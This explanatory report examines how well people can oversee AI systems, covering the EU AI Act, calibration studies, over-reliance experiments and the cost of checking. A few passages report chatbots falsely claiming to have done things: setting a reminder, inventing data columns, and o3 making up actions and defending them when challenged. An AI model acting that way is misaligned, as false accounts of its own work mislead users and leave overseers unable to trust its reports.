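The EDPS also considers it a mistake to assume that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that operators always have real authority to disagree, or that humans and machines naturally compensate for each other's weaknesses. It adds that a decision can still be automated when a person supervises it. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the rating. Where operators rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the system is deciding on its own and to arrange oversight accordingly.

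Ben Green takes the objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. He argues that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies do harm by reassuring the public and giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. He proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before using the algorithm.

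Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident over which she had little control. Elish compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. An official who signs three hundred recommendations a day could easily be blamed in this way, since her name is on every letter.

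The AI Act partly answers both. Oversight under Article 14 is meant above all for risks that persist after the provider has met other requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management, so a human check does not excuse a bad model. The duties fall on providers and deployers. The Act does not make the individual overseer liable for failing to understand the system, and a deployer that gave the overseer no training or authority has broken the law. Removing the official would not obviously help claimants, because they would lose the one person able to notice that their case is unusual.

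This answer does not meet Green's demand for evidence. A deployer can assign a trained official, give her a working stop button, keep its logs and satisfy an inspector without ever finding out whether she catches errors. She can also be blamed in other ways, such as under her employer's disciplinary rules. A private user has no deployer to share the blame with. A line under the chat window may advise her to check important answers, but nothing in the AI Act obliges the provider to tell her which answers most need checking.

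## What it takes to understand a model's capacities, and how far users do

A law can require overseers to understand an AI system without specifying what kind of understanding they need. A person may know how a model works inside, how often it is right overall, which kinds of task it gets wrong, or whether a particular answer is wrong. She can know any one of these without knowing the others, and some are more useful than others for catching errors.

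### Four kinds of understanding

An engineer may be able to explain every step by which a language model turns a sentence into numbers and the numbers into a next word, but he still couldn't tell which of 1,000 benefit recommendations are wrong. The welfare officer who checks them doesn't need most of his knowledge. Some facts about the model's inner workings do help her predict errors that nobody has seen yet. If she knows that the model's training data end in March and that it cannot look anything up, she can expect it to miss a benefit rule that changed in June.

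Average accuracy matters most to the head of the office, who decides whether to use the model and how many people should check it. Whether the officer's checks did any good in the arithmetic of review depended heavily on this average. But the officer cannot tell from the average which files to open.

A user who knows which kinds of task a model fails at knows where to look for errors. Suppose an office worker has a chatbot summarise contracts and has learned that it handles the main text well but omits conditions that appear only in the annexes. She can read the summary of the main text quickly and spend her time on the annexes. This kind of knowledge is the most natural reading of "capacities and limitations" in Article 14 of the AI Act.

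Telling whether a particular answer is wrong depends more on knowing the subject than on knowing the model. A tax adviser who recalculates every figure will find the wrong one even if she has never heard of language models, but then the model has saved her no work. A clerk who reads no Polish may know that the model mistranslates legal terms in Polish letters, but he can't tell whether today's letter contains such a mistake. He can still oversee the translations if he can send the letters with legal terms to a translator.

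An overseer needs to know where the model tends to fail, and she needs a way to check individual answers, whether from her own knowledge, a source or a colleague. Knowledge of the model is unnecessary only when a reliable check is quick, such as searching for a quotation in the original document. When checking takes longer, she has to choose which answers to check, and she can only choose well if she knows where errors are likely.

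### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers rarely ask people to list a model's weaknesses. More often they show people some answers, ask how likely each one is to be right, and compare the replies with the truth. One thing they measure is calibration, the match between how confident someone is in answers and how often those answers are right. To calculate the calibration error, they group the answers by confidence and take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. They then add up the gaps, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the answers:

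calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a user judges 100 answers from a chatbot. She is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, and 42 of them are right. She is 60% confident in each of the other 40, and 22 of them are right. Her accuracy is therefore 70% in the first group and 55% in the second, which leaves gaps of 0.20 and 0.05 between confidence and accuracy. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. She was overconfident in both groups, but the formula uses only the size of each gap, so the result would be the same if she had been underconfident by the same amounts.

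A low calibration error does not make someone good at finding mistakes. In the example, the chatbot got 64 of the 100 answers right. A second user who knows only this average can say "64%" every time. Her calibration error is zero, but she can't tell which 36 answers are wrong. A third user says "90%" for every right answer and "80%" for every wrong one. His calibration error is 0.35, far worse than the other two users', but he could catch every mistake by rejecting any answer he rates below 85%.

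Discrimination here means telling right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the probability that a user gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The user who says "64%" every time scores 0.5, and the one who says "90%" or "80%" scores 1. The user in the worked example scores only 0.58. If she rejected the 40 answers she was less sure of, she would remove half of the wrong ones but also a third of the right ones.

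Calibration roughly means knowing how accurate the model is on average, and discrimination means knowing which answers to reject. An overseer needs both, because someone who ranks the answers perfectly but believes they are all good enough will reject none. She can correct her calibration in a minute if she is given the model's accuracy, but she has no equally simple way to improve her discrimination.

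### How well people judge a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both calibration and discrimination in two sets of experiments with a total of 301 paid online participants in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words.

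A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure how strongly it favours one answer over the others. Steyvers and colleagues call this the model's confidence. The participants never saw it and had only the explanation to rely on. The table gives the results of the first set of experiments, in which 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations.

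| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Model | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | Participants | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Model | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| PaLM2 | Participants | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Model | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | Participants | 0.17 | 0.59 |

The participants were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated the two much better, so the explanations did not convey information that could have helped the participants. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants' calibration error came mainly from overconfidence.

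The size of that overconfidence is partly due to how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. To get a roughly even spread from low to high model confidence, they included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who knew how accurate GPT-4o normally is at trivia would therefore have looked overconfident. The choice of questions does not explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' probabilities did this far better on the same questions.

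The second set of experiments, with the other 179 participants, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at spotting the wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not detectably better at judging the answers either. This is weak evidence about real experts, because participants rated themselves and most lacked specialised knowledge.

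The participants responded to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's confidence, discrimination for GPT-3.5 rose from 0.59 to 0.69. They had picked the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result, but the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65.

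The matched wording helped participants recognise which answers to doubt, but they lacked the knowledge to replace them with better ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's reply, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of the same cases, so their corrections slightly lowered accuracy.

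### What later studies found about models' confidence

Later models answer many more questions correctly than GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, but higher accuracy does not guarantee that their stated confidence is reliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence still exceeded their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models did better than the human tester, and several did worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing.

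A user who wants to know whether to trust an answer may ask the chatbot how sure it is, but the reply may be unreliable. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated answers higher, and with worse calibration, when the answers were presented as the model's own rather than the user's. If the models had mainly been flattering the user, they would have rated the user's answers higher. The result fits a conjecture by Steyvers and colleagues that a model which has already produced an answer goes on to produce text that supports it. They suggest that training on human preferences may also contribute, because people prefer long, detailed explanations.

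Even a well-calibrated model may be unable to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published discrimination scores for models on realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper simulates a model with a score of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate among the rest to 5% also discards 52% of the right answers. If the model answered 1,000 questions, 750 of them correctly, the user would receive about 360 right answers and 19 wrong ones, and no answer to the other 621 questions. Developers have an obvious commercial reason not to withhold so many answers, and the paper reports that most leading models seldom refuse to answer and have high error rates.

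These results concern models' confidence and do not show whether people judge newer models' answers better than the participants judged GPT-3.5's. A user who relies on tone may even be worse at judging a better model's answers, because she sees fewer errors to learn from and those errors sound just like its correct answers.

### Confident wording in several languages

How far users can trust a phrase such as "I'm sure" also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and to express certainty or doubt. Among the answers with the strongest wording, such as "I am 100% sure it is", about 15% were wrong for GPT-4o, 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. GPT-4o's error rate on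 these answers ranged from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin.

Rathi and colleagues tested how people react to such wording with 45 bilingual speakers of English and each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions with the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on replies with strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

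GPT-4o hedged most often in Japanese, whose speakers also tend to hedge. The same bilingual participants relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. Hedging is a weaker sign of doubt where it is polite or customary, and the participants discounted it. An overseer who has learned to judge a chatbot's confidence from its tone in one language can therefore misjudge it in another.

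Rathi and colleagues calculate the risk of over-reliance by multiplying the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong by the share that people rely on. For GPT-4o, the risk is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. This calculation is valid only if people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. They did in the experiment, because participants didn't see the answers, but a person who reads a whole reply may notice an error. The models also date from 2024, and they expressed certainty because the researchers told them to. Without that instruction, models tend to answer without words expressing certainty, and people rely on these plain answers even more than on emphatic ones.

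### Features that users wrongly assume

Some misunderstandings are about what the system can do at all. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 conversations about Python for requests that the chatbot could not carry out. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but could only read and write text. It could not access the web, run programs or remember earlier conversations. A language model picked out likely candidates, and the researchers then read them and found 450 conversations with at least one mistaken assumption.

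| What the user seemed to assume the chatbot could do | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Read web pages or other online sources | 221 |
| Compute results like a calculator | 85 |
| Run code | 84 |
| Produce images, sound or other non-text output | 62 |
| Remember an earlier conversation | 8 |
| Act on the user's own computer | 7 |
| Know about software newer than its training data | 6 |
| Clear the conversation on command | 5 |

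The chatbot often did nothing to correct these assumptions. It explicitly said it could not do something in only 31% of the 450 conversations. One user asked to be reminded to call somebody in two days, and the chatbot replied that it had set the reminder. Another gave it the address of a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse the data. The chatbot invented column names, and when the program crashed, it told the user to check that the columns existed.

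Users seem to have been more likely to discover the chatbot's limits when its failure was visible. The chatbot admitted its limits in 63% of the conversations about images and other non-text output, where a missing picture is hard to hide, but in only 25% of those about web access, where it could write a plausible summary of a page it had never opened. The mistake of assuming web access occurred in more than one conversation at 18% of the internet addresses where someone had made it, while the mistake about non-text output was not repeated at any address. Perhaps people learn from failures they can see, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that users whose request visibly failed may also have given up on the chatbot, leaving no second conversation to count.

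The 450 conversations are 4% of those searched, but the study is better evidence of which mistakes occur than of how often they occur. The screening may have missed many misunderstandings, and some users may have been testing the chatbot or pasting in homework without thinking about what it could do. The mistake about web access is probably the most serious for oversight, because someone who believes that an answer summarises the official documentation has less reason to open it herself.

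Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, so the same assumption about what a chatbot can do may be correct in one product and false in another that looks identical. Models other than those in WildChat also claim to have done things they did not do. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report saying that o3, a later OpenAI model, often made up actions and defended them when challenged.

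### From one success to other tasks

Nobody can try a general-purpose model on everything, so users generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this process in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Survey participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

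For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough that another language model could predict them from the text of the questions. This regularity comes from experience with people. Someone who can solve university physics problems can normally do primary-school sums, but may know nothing about Japanese literature. But a language model's abilities may not cluster the way a person's do.

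Vafa and colleagues express the consequence in a formula. Let *t*(*x*) be 1 if a model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *h*(*x*|*f*) be the share of all questions put to the model that are question *x*. The model's performance in use is

Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) × *t*(*x*)

An ordinary test uses a preset mix of questions, whereas in real use people ask the questions they believe the model can answer. A model that scores higher on the test can therefore do worse in use if its successes lead people to ask it questions it gets wrong.

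In one example, two models both do arithmetic perfectly. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. A user sees that the weaker model is good only at arithmetic, so she gives it only arithmetic questions. She sees the stronger one solve a hard calculus problem, concludes that it is good at mathematics, and gives it all three types of question. With 100 questions of each type, the weaker model gets 100 right and none wrong, while the stronger one gets 200 right and 100 wrong.

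The stronger model gives her 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones, so she is better off with it only if a wrong answer harms her less than a right one helps. Vafa and colleagues also found that the best choice depended on how much harm mistakes do when they applied their model of human beliefs to real language models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes did little harm, but when mistakes did a lot of harm, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people too confident. These comparisons used predicted beliefs rather than observations of people using the models for real work, and the models are now old. The argument still applies to newer models as long as their abilities are uneven in ways that people don't expect.

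Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier". A system may fail at something people find easy and succeed at something they find hard. One would expect users to be more alarmed by a failure on an easy task than on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 577 US adults, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it got right.

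More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and errors on hard ones (25 cents). Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI somewhat more, but this difference did not clearly affect how much they would pay.

The bids also changed less than the error rates did. A participant who cared only about her average winnings and expected the tool to fail as often as it had in the demonstration would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids were all lower, and they fell by 6 cents instead of 20. Caution may explain part of the gap, since participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and could not be sure of doing it well. The bids still suggest that people only partially take in a tool's error rate, even just after watching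 all the errors and seeing a summary of them.

An average bid shows how willing people are to use a tool, but not whether they have learned where it fails. Anthis and colleagues suggest that two things separately influence that willingness. Alignment is whether a tool's pattern of abilities matches what people expected beforehand, and clarity is how certain they are about what the pattern is. A pocket calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, but people know what it can do and rely on it without hesitation. In the experiment, errors on the easiest diagrams were odd but as easy to notice as errors on the hardest. This is moderately good news for oversight, because it means that a model need not fail as a person would. Its failures must still form a pattern that users can learn, which is much easier with ten simple diagrams than with a general chatbot.

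### Corrections can mislead too

People often counter exaggerated ideas about language models with a blunt slogan, such as that they are "just autocomplete". Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that such slogans mislead as much as the belief that a model thinks like a human. Each treats a partial truth as a complete account. Developers do train language models to predict the next word, but this does not determine what a finished product can do. For example, GeneGPT, which lets a model query genetic databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics question test, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

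Lin therefore wants people to describe the abilities of the deployed system, including its instructions, tools and stored information, rather than those of the model alone. The same distinction settles many arguments about whether a chatbot "remembers" its users. The model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, do not change during a conversation. The model can use the text of the current conversation only up to a certain length. The product may also save notes or files and insert them into later conversations. A user who corrects a chatbot on Monday can expect the correction to hold on Tuesday only if the product saves such notes.

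A dismissive slogan can lead people to reject good answers. An officer who believes that her software only strings words together has no reason to take its recommendation seriously when it contradicts her, even if it has found a document that she overlooked. She therefore rejects more correct recommendations, which may leave claimants worse off. Lin offers a conceptual argument, though, and does not measure whether slogans change how people check answers. "It's just autocomplete" may well help a user who would otherwise believe everything. Its main weakness as guidance is that it applies equally to every answer, so it can make her more suspicious without helping her identify which answers deserve suspicion.

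More specific warnings go out of date more easily. Lin cites a warning from the publisher SAGE that some models have learned only from material up to a certain year and may therefore have incomplete information on a topic. This is useful for a system that relies on its training alone, but much less accurate for one that searches current sources. Users of that kind of system should worry about what the search found and whether the answer reports it correctly.

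### Knowledge that goes out of date

Each new version of a model can make users' knowledge of it outdated. A model can also gain a feature without changing its name. O'Brien and colleagues recount that in 2023 OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to run Python programs, at first only for paying subscribers who switched it on and later by default. For a time, whether ChatGPT could run a user's code depended on the date, the user's subscription and a setting.

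Users also cannot assume that a newer model is better in every respect. *ConfidenceBench* found that larger models and those that use more reasoning effort were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Suppose an update to the welfare office's model fixes its trouble with self-employed claimants but introduces a new weakness with claimants who have recently moved. An officer who relies on what she learned last year will spend her time checking the self-employed claimants' files and approve the recent movers' files without careful review, so she might do worse than if she had no particular beliefs about the model.

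This is a good argument against teaching people a list of weaknesses once and never updating it, but it applies less to other kinds of knowledge. After the software changes, the officer still understands benefit law and can still check a figure against a payslip. Some general lessons have also held for several generations of models, such as that a fluent answer may be false and that a model's claim to have opened a document doesn't prove that it did. These lessons help her check an answer, but she needs recent information about her own system to know which answers to check first.

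### What documentation can convey

The provider can best supply some of that information. It can state which version of the model it tested and when, how often the model erred on each kind of task, and what has changed since the last version. If the system displays a confidence score, the provider can report both how well calibrated the score is and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. It can also list what the system does not do. O'Brien and colleagues think that telling users which commonly assumed features are missing, such as web access, may matter more than advertising those that are present, because people tend to overestimate automated assistants. They would put this information outside the conversation, since a chatbot may misstate its own abilities.

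Documentation has limits even if the provider is candid. Vafa and colleagues observe that many uses of a language model have no standard test. A business owner who wants help with emails to clients will find no published score for that, and nobody could build a test for every such task. A provider can split its results into finer categories, but each then contains fewer test cases. Suppose it tests the welfare model on 20 claims from self-employed people who have recently moved, and finds no errors. A model that gets 14% of such claims wrong would pass this test about one time in twenty, so a provider could honestly report "no known problems" when the model has a serious weakness.

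The provider also does not know some of the relevant facts. A company that licenses a model to a welfare office can report how the model performed with access to the claims database. If the office then switches off that access to protect data, the company's manual no longer describes the system the officers use, and only the office can tell them about the change.

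## Why people accept wrong answers from machines

An officer can know where her model tends to fail and still approve one of its wrong recommendations. Psychologists distinguish several ways this happens, although writers on AI often use the terms for them interchangeably. Suppose the welfare model recommends refusing a self-employed claimant. An invoice in the file shows that the claimant qualifies, but the officer signs the refusal.

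The result is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, whatever the reason. The officer may have studied the invoice but misunderstood the rule on self-employed income. In that case, she over-relied on the model even though she was paying attention.

Complacency is a decline in monitoring that comes from good experience with a system. A user who no longer opens most files because she has seen no mistakes for months has become complacent. This effect should be weak in her first week with the system.

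Automation bias can affect a user on her first day. She sees the word "refuse" and accepts it instead of looking through the file. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) quotes the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who described people using automation "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing".

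With anchoring, she reads the whole file but starts from "refuse" and adjusts too little, for instance by deciding that the invoice was probably a one-off payment. A colleague's note could have the same effect, so anchoring is not specific to machines.

When a person signs a refusal that a machine wrongly recommended, the signed refusal looks the same whatever caused the person to accept it. Most experiments count such results without establishing the cause. The AI Act describes automation bias as relying too much on a system's output, which is broad enough to cover all of the causes.

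### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers usually measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of right recommendations that they reject. In the arithmetic of review, these were 1 − *d* and *f*. Neither number is informative alone, because an officer can reduce her over-reliance to zero by rejecting every recommendation.

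In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. They point out that agreement with a system doesn't show whether people have done this. A person who accepts a wrong answer may have been about to give the same answer herself.

Most of the experiments they reviewed deal with this by asking participants for an answer, showing them the AI's answer and letting them revise their own. If someone switches from right to wrong, the advice changed their mind. But participants have to commit to an answer first, which many users never do. Another solution is to have people do some of the task without AI, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did in *AI Knows Best?*.

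Forty-seven trained tutors and 48 other people, recruited online, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Each person judged 20 responses without help and 20 with each of four interfaces that showed a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-4, with or without explanations. The verdict was right for 16 of every 20 responses. The table averages the results across these four interfaces.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Others, no AI | Others, with AI |
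|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| Wrong where the AI was right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |
| Right overall | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |

In the columns with AI, the first row shows over-reliance and the second shows under-reliance. These raw figures can overstate the AI's effect, because people also make errors without it. The tutors accepted 69.6% of the wrong verdicts, but they got 51.6% of those tasks wrong without AI. The AI therefore added about 18 percentage points to their errors on these tasks, and 26 points to the other participants' errors.

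Chen and colleagues conclude that novices over-rely on AI and experts under-rely on it. The tutors, who were more suspicious, accepted two fewer wrong verdicts per 100 tasks than the novices but rejected almost six more right ones. However, they were experts only by training, since they did no better than the novices without AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who think they know a task than about people who are better at it.

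### An AI system that gradually breaks down

The tutoring AI was equally reliable throughout, but Schlicker and colleagues tested what happens when a system deteriorates and nobody tells its users. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions described an AI system that had been 96% accurate in validation.

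The researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to see the recommendation before hearing the sound. The other half first classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The researchers expected the second procedure to help. It is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that make people think before they can rely on advice.

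Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Each question had two possible answers, and every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants agreed with a wrong recommendation about 42% of the time in that block. They resisted the AI to some extent, since they were right more often than it was in the last three blocks, but they would have done better without it. One group gave a first answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Those first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, and from the second block on they were more accurate than the participants' final answers.

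Judging first did not protect people. In the last block, the group that judged before seeing the recommendation was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. With ten recordings per block and 24 people per group, the difference is little more than one recording per person, which is too small to conclude that judging first does harm. But the result does suggest that anchoring is not the whole explanation, because the people who judged first had formed a view before they saw the recommendation.

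After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it was less reliable.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people may have doubted themselves when the AI contradicted them. In the group that judged first, people's confidence in their unaided judgements fell earlier than their trust in the AI did, even though those judgements remained about as accurate as before.

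The experiment is an imperfect model of hospital work. Participants had only the recording and a few facts about the patient, and real malfunctions are often subtler than a slide to zero. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results. The mismatched pictures may also have confused people in the last block, but unaided judgements made with the same pictures stayed fairly accurate. Fatigue and competing demands would probably make the task harder on a ward.

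### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people whether they trust a system is much easier than finding out which of its errors they accept. Participants in the heart-sound experiment rated the statement "I trust the system" on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average rating fell from 3.40 in the first block to 3.03 in the last. Over the same period, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, but a hospital that monitored only these ratings would have seen just a slight drop in trust.

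Raees and Papangelis define trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and one can occur without the other. An officer may distrust her software but follow it because she has 15 seconds per file, while another may trust it and still check every figure.

In the chatbot experiments reported in Shaw and Nave (2026), *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. A trust rating can therefore help identify who is likely to accept a system's output. It can't show whether that person accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones, because a high rating may reflect either an excellent system or a gullible user.

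### Overseers who reject good advice and absorb bad advice

People also fail as overseers when they follow a system only loosely. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, the professionals followed neither of the two AI systems closely and showed no preference for the one designed to reduce bias (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

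The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much borrowed money to return. They used the results to train models that predicted how a person would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other data and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In one experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants twelve times. Some had no AI, some saw grades from a fair model and some saw grades from a generic one. The experimenters told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on the actual performance of one of the applicants they chose.

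Even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The models' influence was weak, but it still changed who was hired or received a loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Their own preferences still affected their choices under both models, so they overrode the fair model partly to select the kind of applicant they already liked.

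The European Commission's summaries of this result give quite different impressions. In 2024, it wrote that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". A year later, it stressed that they were just as likely to follow a model whether or not it was programmed for fairness. Both statements are accurate, but someone who reads only the later one could easily think that the professionals obediently approved discriminatory recommendations.

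The discriminatory models were also more accurate than the fair ones, at about 91% against 85%, although the researchers did not check these figures on separate data. A recommendation could therefore be a good prediction and still be discriminatory. To call it over-reliance when the overseer accepted such a recommendation is to assume that her task included avoiding discrimination, but her pay depended only on performance.

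### Cognitive surrender

Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as a calculation, and keeps thinking about the rest. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because the person stops deliberating altogether.

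Their three experiments, published as a preprint, used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short justification.

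In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions each. Those without the chatbot got 46% right. Those with it got 71% right when it was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half the questions and, when they did, followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach on their own, and someone who had already settled on ten cents when the chatbot agreed was counted as having surrendered. The comparison with the group that had no chatbot is more reliable. A chatbot set to be wrong lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all questions. If it had no effect on people who didn't open it, it caused about 27 additional errors for every 100 questions on which people opened it. That is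 a large effect, but it accounts for only about a third of the wrong answers that people followed.

When the chatbot was wrong half the time, its users got about 51% of the questions right on average, about five points more than people without it. But their confidence was almost 12 points higher, so they were more overconfident.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how well people distinguished right from wrong advice. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid half the participants for right answers and told them after each question whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. The experiment cannot separate the effects of payment and feedback, and few chatbot users learn within seconds that an answer was wrong.

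Payment and feedback also improved people's own thinking, raising accuracy from 42% to 64% without the chatbot and from 31% to 46% when the chatbot was wrong. A wrong chatbot therefore reduced accuracy at least as much for the motivated participants (18 points) as for the others (11 points), because their accuracy without it was higher.

The experiments show strong over-reliance but give less evidence for the mental state that "surrender" suggests. Shaw and Nave classify a response as surrender if the person followed a wrong answer, even if that person thought hard and found the chatbot's justification convincing.

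### Why a more accurate system is harder to oversee

An overseer with limited time has less reason to check a more accurate system. Suppose a welfare officer needs five minutes to check a file, catches half of the model's errors, and saves two hours of later correspondence for each error she catches. If the model errs in 10% of cases, a check saves her 0.10 × 0.5 × 120 = 6 minutes on average, one minute more than it takes. If the model errs in 2% of cases, a check saves her 1.2 minutes on average, which is less than the five minutes it takes.

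In general, let *e* be the error rate, *d* the share of errors that a check catches, *L* the loss from an error that gets through and *k* the cost of checking. Ignoring any errors that the check itself introduces, checking pays if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*

In the example, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 8%. An officer who stops checking the better model is responding sensibly to how little she gains from checking, rather than showing a weakness of character.

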